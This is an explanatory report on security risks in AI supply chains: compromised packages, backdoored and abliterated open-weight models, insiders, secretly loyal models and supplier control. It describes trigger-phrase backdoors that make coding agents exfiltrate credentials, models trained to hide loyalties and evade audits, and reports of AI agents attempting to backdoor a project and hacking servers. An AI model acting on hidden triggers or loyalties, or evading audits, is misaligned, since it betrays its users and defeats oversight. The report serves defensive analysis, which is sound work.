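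Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* reports that JFrog considered only 10 of the 100 models "truly malicious" and thought that most were tests by researchers. The article doesn't say how long the models were available or what anybody lost, although users' complaints about one of them suggested that it had harmed people. The case is good evidence that attackers can compromise devices through uploaded models, though only weak evidence of damage. Hugging Face was already scanning pickle files, but it labelled suspicious ones "unsafe" without blocking downloads, and JFrog got its own test model past the scan.

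### Shai-Hulud, 2025: a worm in npm

In September 2025 a worm (malware that spreads by itself) infected more than 500 npm packages, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). The attackers probably got in through phishing messages that imitated npm, according to SecuriTricks' *"Shai-Hulud" Worm Compromises npm Ecosystem in Supply Chain Attack* (2025). CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces the outbreak to a package called @ctrl/tinycolor.

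Installing an infected package set off a script that searched the developer's computer for logins and keys, including those for GitHub and for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The worm sent these credentials to the attacker and also posted them in a public GitHub repository. It then logged in to npm as the developer, added its code to the developer's other packages and published the infected versions. Anyone who installed one of these versions could spread the worm further.

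CISA advised organisations to go back to package versions from before 16 September and replace all developers' credentials immediately. Fortinet dates the first report of a second wave to 24 November. The worm was not aimed at AI, but the ministry's assistant could easily use npm packages for the screen that shows analysts their rankings.

### LiteLLM, 2026: a stolen publishing token

LiteLLM lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, so a machine that runs it may hold the keys to several AI services. The automated pipeline that builds each release checked the code with Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised. LiteLLM's developers believe the compromised scanner exposed the credentials that the attackers used on 24 March 2026 to bypass the pipeline and upload two malicious versions to PyPI. Both versions searched for passwords, SSH keys and cloud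 credentials and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own.

Published accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counts more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time is more credible because people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 downloads, even if every user had received a malicious version.

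Neither account estimates how many credentials the attackers stole. The theft was part of a longer campaign. Akamai reports that the same group apparently used stolen credentials to attack a product of the security company Checkmarx the day before and the Telnyx package three days later. A ransomware group then announced a partnership with the attackers, so some victims may not have been harmed until later.

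The attackers' mistake helped expose them, as Thompson's had with his compiler. According to Integrity360, a flaw made the malware start more and more copies of itself until it crashed a machine at the company FutureSearch, whose staff investigated. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion with spam after the staff raised the alarm.

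### Later attacks, and the missing case of altered weights

Attackers have continued to target the tools used with AI models. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours to users of Cursor, a code editor. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that it reached at most 5,000 of them. The added code tried to give the attacker a permanent login to the developer's computer. It also sent out the names, though not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys.

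AI agents also attacked software suppliers in 2026, both in tests and in practice. In a test, an Anthropic model tried to backdoor a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers.

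The PyTorch, Hugging Face, Shai-Hulud, LiteLLM and Claude Code attackers stole credentials or ran code on other people's machines. No published account of these attacks describes a change to what a model had learned. The closest thing to an exception is the unproven claim that Pliny the Liberator poisoned DeepSeek's R1.

This supports the view that attackers prefer quicker methods, such as stealing passwords. But the record probably understates tampering with weights compared with credential theft, because a backdoored model may show nothing unusual for years. The LiteLLM malware, by contrast, contacted a strange server and crashed a computer within about an hour.

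Credential theft can also be the first step towards altering a model. Many organisations keep weights in cloud storage, and the attackers behind the Shai-Hulud and LiteLLM compromises were looking for cloud keys. If they obtained a key that allowed changes to the stored files, they could replace the model.

### Which security measures would have helped

The simplest protection is a lock file, which lists the exact version and checksum of every package an application uses. The installer rejects anything else. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version, so they automatically took the newest one. People who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image were safe because it specified fixed versions.

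PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx releases, which PyPI quarantined within four hours. It would have been less effective against the fake PyTorch package. If that package appeared on 25 December, the installer would have accepted it from the 28th, two days before anyone raised the alarm. A cooldown also delays urgent fixes, so some update tools ignore it for security updates.

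Cooldowns work only if somebody finds the malware before they end. Researchers scan many new packages, but FutureSearch noticed the LiteLLM attack because a machine crashed. A three-day wait would make little difference for a backdoored model, because nobody would have a reason to look for the backdoor until its trigger appeared.

A digital signature would have given little protection against baller423, who could have put a valid signature on the malicious model under that name. A signature also can't be trusted if someone has stolen the signing key.

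A build attestation is a signed record of how a file was made, such as "this service built the file with this checksum from this version of the source code". The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets increasingly strict requirements for such records. At its first build level, a producer must supply a record of how it built the package. At the second, a hosted build service must create and sign the record. At the third, the service must also prevent builds from interfering with one another and keep its signing keys out of reach of the build instructions.

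An attestation could have exposed the fake LiteLLM releases, because the attackers had bypassed the normal build process. PyPI supports attestations through Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones and lets users see whether a release came from the normal build process. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted Trusted Publishers after the attacks. But users have to check the attestation, and a correct one doesn't help if the malicious code is already in the source.

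A software bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions. It speeds up the response to an attack but doesn't stop one. When CISA warned about Shai-Hulud, organisations with up-to-date lists could search them for infected packages, including those several layers down in the chain of dependencies, while organisations without lists had to examine each system. A bill of materials for an AI system can also list the base model, the datasets and each round of fine-tuning, which would help the ministry if it learned that one of them was corrupted.

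The incident reports suggest how these measures would have performed:

| Attack | Likely to have stopped it | Of little use |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly | A lock file with the checksum of the real torchtriton | A three-day wait, for people who installed it in the last two days |
| Hugging Face models | Accepting only safetensors files, with no extra code | A signature from the uploader |
| Shai-Hulud | Fixed versions from before the attack, and developer logins that resist phishing | Checking only that the package came from the developer's account |
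| LiteLLM | Fixed versions, a three-day wait or an attestation check | Reading the public source code, which was clean |
| Claude Code extension | A delay before installing new versions | Checking the copy in Microsoft's own marketplace, where nobody reported a malicious version |

Known security practice could therefore have closed most of these routes, but many developers and users had not adopted it. The evidence that safeguards work is weaker for AI agents, which can use tools and act on what they read. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases where a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. The safeguard had been directly assessed against that attack in only 278 of these cases (42%), and strong protection was uncommon.

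### What a signature on the weights leaves open

After the attack, LiteLLM's team compared the contents of every published package from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code it should have been built from, and all of them matched. This was useful because people can read the source code, and a package that matches harmless source code is also harmless.

A signature on a model's weights can't provide the same assurance, because it shows which company released them but not what the model will do. A training attestation could also show which data and code the company used. That would make it harder for the ministry's contractor to secretly add a round of training, provided the attestation came from a system the contractor couldn't control. It still wouldn't reveal a backdoor learned from poisoned examples in the approved data. Verma and Patel warn in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*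 that a backdoored model is almost invisible to code review and bills of materials.

The ministry can't settle the matter by repeating the training either, because a second run will normally produce different weights. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. Developers can record and reuse those choices, but small differences in arithmetic remain.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds each result back to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. During training, thousands of chips work on parts of the same sum, and the order in which the system adds their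 results can vary from run to run. Each update to the weights builds on the last, so a tiny early difference can grow until two runs produce models that differ in almost every weight.

Developers can force the chips to add in a fixed order, though this usually slows them down. A reviewer would also need the same kind of chips, the same software and all the training data, which companies seldom release. Without an exact match, the reviewer couldn't tell whether a difference came from rounding or from tampering. Comparing how the two models behave on ordinary tests wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally on them.

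### Cheap backdoors in coding models

*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on 6 October 2026 by Prince Chaddha of the security company ProjectDiscovery, demonstrates how easily somebody could exploit this gap. Chaddha ran a backdoored open-weight model with 7 billion parameters through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model made the agent send a project's credentials to an outsider. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb writes that the model behaved normally on other requests and puts the cost at less than $50.

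The title refers to abliteration, a technique that takes little compute and stops a model from refusing requests by finding the direction in its weights that corresponds to refusal and subtracting it. Chaddha considers this the most popular reason for downloading altered weights without checking them, and Hugging Face has abliterated versions of most popular open-weight models. A checksum of the original can't verify an abliterated model, because the customer wants weights that differ from the original.

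Other demonstrations show how ordinary a trigger can be. In Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, the phrase "summarize today's meetings" prompted a version of the Qwen model to steal passwords and the record of the session. The model in AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* added an extra line, without any trigger phrase, when it recognised code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It repaired security flaws in other projects correctly. In the demonstration, the extra line only printed the word "Hacked".

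These experiments show that a small team can build such a model cheaply, but not that many people would download it or that criminals have tried this. ProjectDiscovery also has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells security products.

Microsoft researchers have shown that an attacker can add a backdoor to a model without retraining it. Their method, Lazarus, changes fewer than 10 rarely used neurons, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The altered neurons detect a trigger and force the model to write the attacker's command. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which an agent running on an 8-billion-parameter model worked normally on a server for three turns. It then met a "connection refused" error and issued a command to download and run an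 outside script.

To use Lazarus, an attacker must be able to alter the model's weights. Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use it in a real attack. The company advises customers to compare each version of a model with its declared original before use and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, whereas Lazarus makes large changes in a few places, so the edit should stand out. An attacker who planted a backdoor by fine-tuning might leave no such pattern.

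Microsoft therefore also recommends limiting what a compromised agent can do by restricting its permissions and network access and requiring a person to approve risky actions. Those limits could have stopped ProjectDiscovery's model from sending credentials to an outsider. They would not have stopped AISLE's model from adding a line to the Linux kernel, because that model was meant to write code, so someone reviewing the repair would have had to notice the line.

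## Insiders and the prospect of secretly loyal models

Reviews, permissions and signatures depend on the people who operate them. An insider may be one of those people, whereas an outsider has to deceive or get past them.

### What an insider can do that an outsider cannot

Someone who poisons web pages has to guess what the developer's filters will discard, but an employee who can read the filters' code can test poisoned text on a copy until it passes. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that an insider could attack the filter itself, by swapping in a less accurate one or corrupting its training data. If harmful text then got through, colleagues might assume the filter had simply missed it.

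An employee with the right access can add examples directly to private post-training data and choose when the model will learn them. The employee may also be able to check internal test results to see whether the model learned the planted behaviour, and try again if it didn't. An outsider usually has to wait for the finished model to find out.

Some changes need no training. Most chatbots and assistants work from a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Anyone who can edit this text can change the model's answers to every user within minutes. The weights stay the same, so their checksum still matches. Banerjee and Aarne add that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, which would let one insider activate behaviour that someone else had planted months earlier.

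Most controls also allow exceptions, because engineers sometimes have to repair a failing system immediately. Whoever approves the exceptions can use them to push through a harmful change. In the ministry, an administrator could claim that the ranking assistant needed an urgent fix, skip the review, and add an instruction to treat reports from one region as routine. That one instruction might do as much damage as hundreds of false rankings in the training data.

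### Sabotage, theft and spying

Sabotage damages or alters a system. Theft copies weights, code or documents and leaves the originals unchanged, and spying gathers information such as a company's plans. The same access can serve all three, and a spy who learned how the data filters work could more easily tamper with a model later. But evidence that an employee copied or overheard something is not evidence that the employee altered anything, and public discussion of "insider threats" at AI companies often fails to distinguish clearly between them.

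#### ByteDance, 2024

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial models were not affected, and that online rumours of damage involving more than 8,000 chips and tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated. In November, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

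If the accusation is true, the intern sabotaged colleagues' work. ByteDance did not claim that the intern had planted hidden behaviour in a model. The case suggests that access to the training system matters more than rank, since an intern has very little authority.

#### xAI, 2025

In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok discovered an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, who owns the company, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company removed the instruction.

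On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early that morning, bypassing its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

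Users noticed the May change within hours because the answers were so strange. A subtler instruction, such as one to be slightly kinder to a certain company, could have gone unnoticed for much longer. Everything known about who made the two changes comes from xAI. A customer cannot tell from outside whether an employee acted alone or followed an order that the company later disowned.

#### OpenAI, 2026

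The most recent case is an allegation of eavesdropping. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) relays the US Justice Department's account. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was plugged into the television's USB port. Prosecutors say that cameras showed an OpenAI engineer on several dates near the room, which he had no permission to enter, and that security staff found a second recorder in a bag with his wallet and identity card.

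The FBI arrested the engineer, a Saudi national, on 9 October. Prosecutors later said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens from meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times, reports that prosecutors counted more than 160 hours of audio, including a meeting with representatives of a foreign government.

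Prosecutors wrote that he was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government during the weeks he was recording. His lawyer replied that he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government". Both statements appear in Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), whose headline presents the accusation as fact. The indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting conversations, not with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

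The judge, Alex Tse, later granted the defendant bail of $1 million, remarking that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that prosecutors had told the court the week before that they knew of no evidence that the defendant had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the bail hearing, however, they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. He has pleaded not guilty. The court has set his trial for 20 January, and his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

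OpenAI says it has no evidence that user data, code or model parameters leaked, according to Fakti's *Spy microphone in toilet paper*. The charge concerns confidentiality, not a change to a model, so even if a jury convicts him, we will learn little about how easily an insider could corrupt a model.

In the OpenAI bugging case, prosecutors allege that the defendant used an internal AI tool to look up the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. Such a tool would save a spy time, as it does honest employees, but it also keeps a record of their questions, which prosecutors are now using. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want AI companies to restrict employees' access to sensitive information more tightly.

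#### No known backdoor by an insider

Nobody has publicly identified an insider who planted a backdoor in a leading model. The only attack outside a laboratory that Banerjee and Aarne cite is the suspected poisoning of DeepSeek's R1 by Pliny the Liberator, an outsider. The lack of a public case is weak reassurance, because a company that found such a backdoor would have reasons to keep quiet. Still, the evidence doesn't support the claim that insiders have already done this.

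### Why executives are harder to check

An employee normally needs permission to make an unusual change, whereas a chief executive is the person others ask for it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, points out that executives may also have access to internal versions of a model without the usual refusals. Such a version could help an executive with work that the public model would decline.

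An executive would want the model to have a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses "principal" for the person or organisation that benefits from such a loyalty. It describes these loyalties by how often they are active and how much freedom the model has in serving the principal. A backdoor that triggers a fixed reply to a fixed phrase is active only when that phrase appears and gives the model no choice in how to act. At the other extreme, a model would look for opportunities to serve the principal in every conversation and choose its own methods. It might recommend the principal's allies for jobs and play down reports that could embarrass the principal, but do neither when it suspected a test.

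For now, an executive would need engineers to build a secretly loyal model, and any of them could refuse or reveal the plan. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., Forethought, 2025) describes how more capable AI could remove that obstacle. In its scenario, a company first replaces its senior engineers with AI systems that follow any lawful instruction from management. The chief executive then privately tells those systems to make the next model secretly loyal. That model helps design its successor and passes the loyalty on. Eventually an army or a ministry starts using a loyal model without any employee of the company having known about the plan.

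The argument holds only if the AI systems that replace the engineers are good enough to carry out the research and obedient enough not to object. Forethought describes a company in which some engineers ask for stricter ethical limits on these systems, and managers refuse because the limits would slow the work. This is plausible because managers could make that choice for ordinary commercial reasons, long before anyone thought of abusing the systems.

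Greater capability would also make the loyalty more useful. The LessWrong essay names three abilities that could make it catastrophic, which are training new models without human help, persuading people better than any human can, and controlling robots or other machines. The essay says the ability to train new models will probably come first and acknowledges that the danger from persuasion is speculative. A loyal model's best strategy might be to behave perfectly for years while passing its loyalty to its successors. If so, a long record of good behaviour would give a customer very little evidence that a model has no secret loyalty.

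This reasoning is about future systems, and Forethought says it requires AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. The claim about oversight is better supported because it applies to companies as they are now, since a rule doesn't bind an executive who can waive it, however capable the company's models are.

### Experiments with hidden loyalties

Researchers have begun to build small secretly loyal models to test whether auditors can find them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters). Each was trained to favour one politician in a single kind of situation. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

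The training set contained 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged the user. In others, the user's situation was slightly different or the act would have helped another politician, and the model refused. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the refusals also encouraged violence on behalf of the wrong politician in 19 of 100 test conversations, while the version trained with them never did.

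All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions. They did so in no more than 2.5% of conversations with the wrong situation and no more than 1% of those with the wrong politician.

The researchers then audited the models through conversation alone, without looking at the weights. They asked the models directly about hidden loyalties, gave them the beginning of a reply to finish, and had them write out a private plan. They also had the models continue raw text or play both sides of a conversation. They used each method 30 times on each model and varied how much the auditor knew.

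| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method on the three models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation in which this loyalty appears | 0% |
| The politician, but not the situation | 17% |

Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations, did no better when it wasn't given the politician's name. When it was given both the name and the situation, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models. But the smallest model gave replies that looked loyal in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, so an auditor who didn't compare the trained and untrained models could easily have mistaken a clean model for a loyal one.

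Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers diluted the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate a random sample of 100. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, the monitor gave its highest rating to seven conversations, five of which were harmful. At 3.125%, it gave that rating to three, one of which was harmful. On average, a sample would contain about 12 harmful conversations at the higher concentration and three at the lower, so the monitor probably missed more than half of them. But finding one would be enough to start an investigation.

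This protects a company only if the monitor sees all the data and the attacker writes openly harmful examples. An insider might instead use a technique like Phantom Transfer, which planted preferences through harmless-looking text. Lamerton and Roger also didn't test methods that look inside the model. Their model falls far short of the loyal model that Forethought fears, because it responded to one kind of conversation and had no plan for helping the politician.

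*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on a wider range of hidden behaviours. The researchers made 56 versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then gave up to ten guesses about its behaviour. One of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time when the agent used only ordinary conversation, and 58.0% of the time when it had the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

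Much of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. The tools helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. A real attacker would presumably choose whatever was hardest to find. The overall success rates also cover behaviours as obvious as constant flattery, so they shouldn't be read as rates for secret loyalties.

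Sources disagree about how much access to a model's internal workings helps auditors. Banerjee and Aarne expect internal inspection to catch more than conversation does, and the Anthropic auditing game also suggested this. But the agent in *AuditBench* did best with tools that only changed how it questioned the model, and one tool that altered the model's internal signals to make it more honest cut the agent's success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could uncover useful clues that the agent then failed to use well. A skilled human investigator might do better, so the result is stronger evidence against today's automated auditors than against internal inspection.

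### Obstacles to a secret loyalty

The LessWrong essay gives several reasons to think that secret loyalties would be hard to install and keep, although its author expects them to become a serious risk within a few years. According to the essay, a secret loyalty would be catastrophic only if the model learned the intended loyalty, could conceal it, and was both capable enough and in a position to act on it.

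The intended loyalty may be the easiest of these to achieve, although the effects of training can spread further than an attacker wants. In the essay's hypothetical example, someone tries to make a model favour North Korea on a few subjects and ends up with one that praises dictatorships in general, which people would soon notice. But the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's work stayed narrow, so this obstacle is weaker than the example suggests.

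Installing a loyalty still takes more work than installing a backdoor. When Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to respond to a fixed phrase, it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. The narrow loyalty needed the whole training set to reach about 70%. According to the essay, a serious secret loyalty is too difficult for one researcher to install without a lot of help from AI. Two people built the narrow version, but they had full control of a small model and no colleagues to deceive.

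The loyalty would also have to survive later training. If somebody adds it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of legitimate training may erase it. The attacker could train the model to resist correction, but that adds another behaviour for testers to find. Adding the loyalty at the very end would be safer for the attacker, but companies now keep training their models after release, so even a late addition may face further training.

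An executive who relied on AI researchers would have to tell them what to do, and the essay suggests that companies monitor those instructions. A person's instructions are easier to understand than the output of a very capable AI system. The suggestion is good for controlling engineers but less convincing for executives, who the essay says can bypass monitoring. For monitoring to work on executives, their instructions would have to go into a record that they could neither turn off nor edit.

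The number of likely principals is small as well. The essay estimates that auditors need to consider about 25 people of high priority, such as senior officials and company leaders, or 500 to 2,000 if they include everyone with access to training. Lamerton and Roger agree that auditors can test for particular names but think that an exhaustive search would cost too much. The arithmetic shows why both can be right. Suppose an auditor tests 25 people in 100 situations each and holds 20 conversations for every combination:

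25 × 100 × 20 = 50,000 conversations

A large company could manage that, but with 2,000 people the total would be 4 million. The auditor would also have to think of the right situation and compare each conversation with one that used somebody else's name.

Even when a model really does favour someone, the cause may be innocent. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes how, in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said that nobody had intended this and that it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The model was favouring its owner, but investigators would need the training records, not just the behaviour, to tell whether anyone had planned it.

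Together, these obstacles make a broad secret loyalty unlikely today. They do much less to prevent an engineer or contractor from planting a simple backdoor, which needs few examples and doesn't require a very intelligent model. The obstacles would also weaken as AI took over more of the research, because fewer people would be able to see what was happening.

### Controls on insiders and their limits

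The most familiar safeguard is to require a second person's approval. Suppose each of two engineers notices 80% of harmful changes. If they judge independently, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, but if the second trusts the first, 20% will get through. If both do whatever the chief executive asks, the rule gives no protection against the chief executive. At least one approver should therefore report to somebody else, such as an independent board member. The rule has to cover system prompts and emergency repairs as well as weights, since the xAI changes didn't touch the weights.

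Banerjee and Aarne want companies to record who approved a model's release, what tests it passed and how they intended it to behave. These records help only if a saboteur can't rewrite them unnoticed. One safeguard is to include in each entry a checksum of the previous entry. If somebody alters an old entry, its checksum no longer matches the one stored in the entry after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate the later checksums, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outsider. The log's usefulness still depends on the people who read it, because an entry such as "updated 4,000 training examples" could describe routine work or sabotage.

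Separating duties means that the person who prepares a change can't also approve and release it. Dividing the data filters among several teams, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, takes this further, but they admit that it may make the filters worse and give more power to the few people who understand the whole system. They also suggest planting known harmful samples to check that the filters still catch them. The filter's engineers shouldn't know which samples these are, or a saboteur among them could make the filter catch those and miss others.

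Vetting can reveal a false identity, a criminal record or an undisclosed payment, but not a grudge that begins after somebody is hired. It also encourages employers to treat nationality as evidence of disloyalty. Fakti reports that the engineer in the OpenAI case had worked for Meta, Microsoft and SAP, and Antena 3 reports that Saudi newspapers had praised him as a technology pioneer. A background check would have found a successful career and public ties to his own country, neither of which is a sign of disloyalty.

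The law may deter some insiders. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. They expect prosecutors to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases, but they know of no court that has applied it to an employee who corrupted a model using access the company had granted. Legislatures could remove that doubt more easily than they could solve the technical problems.

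Colleagues are often the first to notice misconduct, and they need a safe way to report it. In May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from agreements under which they could have lost their shares for criticising the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Such laws are among the few measures that work against misconduct by a chief executive. But they depend on an employee noticing the misconduct, so they become less useful as a company replaces its engineers with AI.

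Forethought proposes that companies train the AI systems that do their research to refuse requests to insert secret loyalties, and build security that holds even against senior executives. It concedes that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks that government oversight and limits built into the technology a contract covers would be harder for that leader to remove alone. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that public scrutiny can restrain a loyalty that a company discloses, but that finding a concealed one takes technical work.

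That makes outside audits important. In the experiments, conversation with the finished model revealed almost nothing, but the training data contained evidence that Lamerton and Roger's monitor could detect. Auditors should therefore be able to choose their own samples of the data, read the logs of training and of instructions to AI researchers, and inspect the weights. They also need their own tools, because a company's monitor could itself be compromised. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens a model's conversations.

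The ministry could ask for all this in its contract, but a supplier with many larger customers might refuse, and the developer of a free open-weight model has no contract with the ministry. The ministry would have more success with its own safeguards. It could require two people to approve any change to the assistant's instructions and keep a record that its administrators can't edit.

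## Suppliers that keep control of a model after delivery

The ministry can require two of its staff to approve every change to its assistant, but a supplier may be able to change the model without asking the ministry. The supplier's control after delivery depends mainly on whose computers hold the weights.

### What a supplier can still change

A supplier that hosts the model can replace it, edit its system prompt, tighten its filters or close the customer's account, and the customer sees only the answers. Some suppliers let customers request a particular dated version, but the customer has no file to check and must trust that the version hasn't changed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT without users having to install anything, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering.

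A model can also run in a cloud rented from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft. If the customer keeps the weights in its own account, the supplier has only the access that the customer grants. If the cloud company runs the model as a service, the cloud company can replace or stop it, and its contract with the supplier may require it to. The supplier also keeps some control if the model depends on anything the supplier still operates, such as a licence check.

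On a network with no internet connection, somebody has to carry in each new version. The supplier can't see the customer's questions or alter the installed copy, but it can withhold the next version or stop sending engineers when something breaks. The customer is then left with a working model that gradually becomes outdated.

A supplier could use these powers to sabotage the model secretly, shut it off from a distance, update it without notice, or openly refuse certain uses. What is possible varies with the type of deployment:

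| What the supplier does | Supplier hosts the model | Model runs in the customer's cloud | Copy on an isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage | Possible at any time | Possible in a new version, or through software the supplier still runs | Possible only before delivery |
| Remote shut-off | Immediate | Possible if there is a licence check or the cloud company cooperates | Not possible, but the supplier can withhold later versions |
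| Update without notice | Easy | Possible if updates install automatically | Only as undisclosed changes in a version that the customer installs |
| Declared refusal | By contract, filters or training | By contract or training, and sometimes filters | By contract or training |

An isolated network rules out remote control, but it doesn't protect against anything the supplier trained into the model beforehand. The Sleeper Agents models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and they needed no connection to Anthropic to do so. A supplier could in principle use such a trigger to shut the model off at a later date. Refusals that the supplier has disclosed can also be part of the weights, and disconnecting the network doesn't remove them.

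An unannounced update can cause problems even when the supplier means well. A supplier might fix one flaw and unknowingly change how the model ranks reports from a particular region. If the ministry installs each update itself instead of letting updates install automatically, it can test the new version first and keep the old one in case of trouble.

### How the Pentagon ran Claude

The best-documented dispute over a supplier's control is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies.

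Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave as intended, running software that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and making customers accept a usage policy. The monitoring software in Claude Gov is much weaker because it can't block anything and records risk scores that Anthropic can't see.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the evidence before the court, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

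Anthropic also could not open, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department had installed it. Claude can't be patched like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. The department and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. Two Anthropic executives gave this account, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the government offered no evidence against it. In terms of control, Claude Gov was therefore much closer to a copy on an isolated network than to a chatbot that the supplier hosts.

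### From a contract dispute to a supply-chain risk

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

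Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree, saying he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk. He also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and compelled it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

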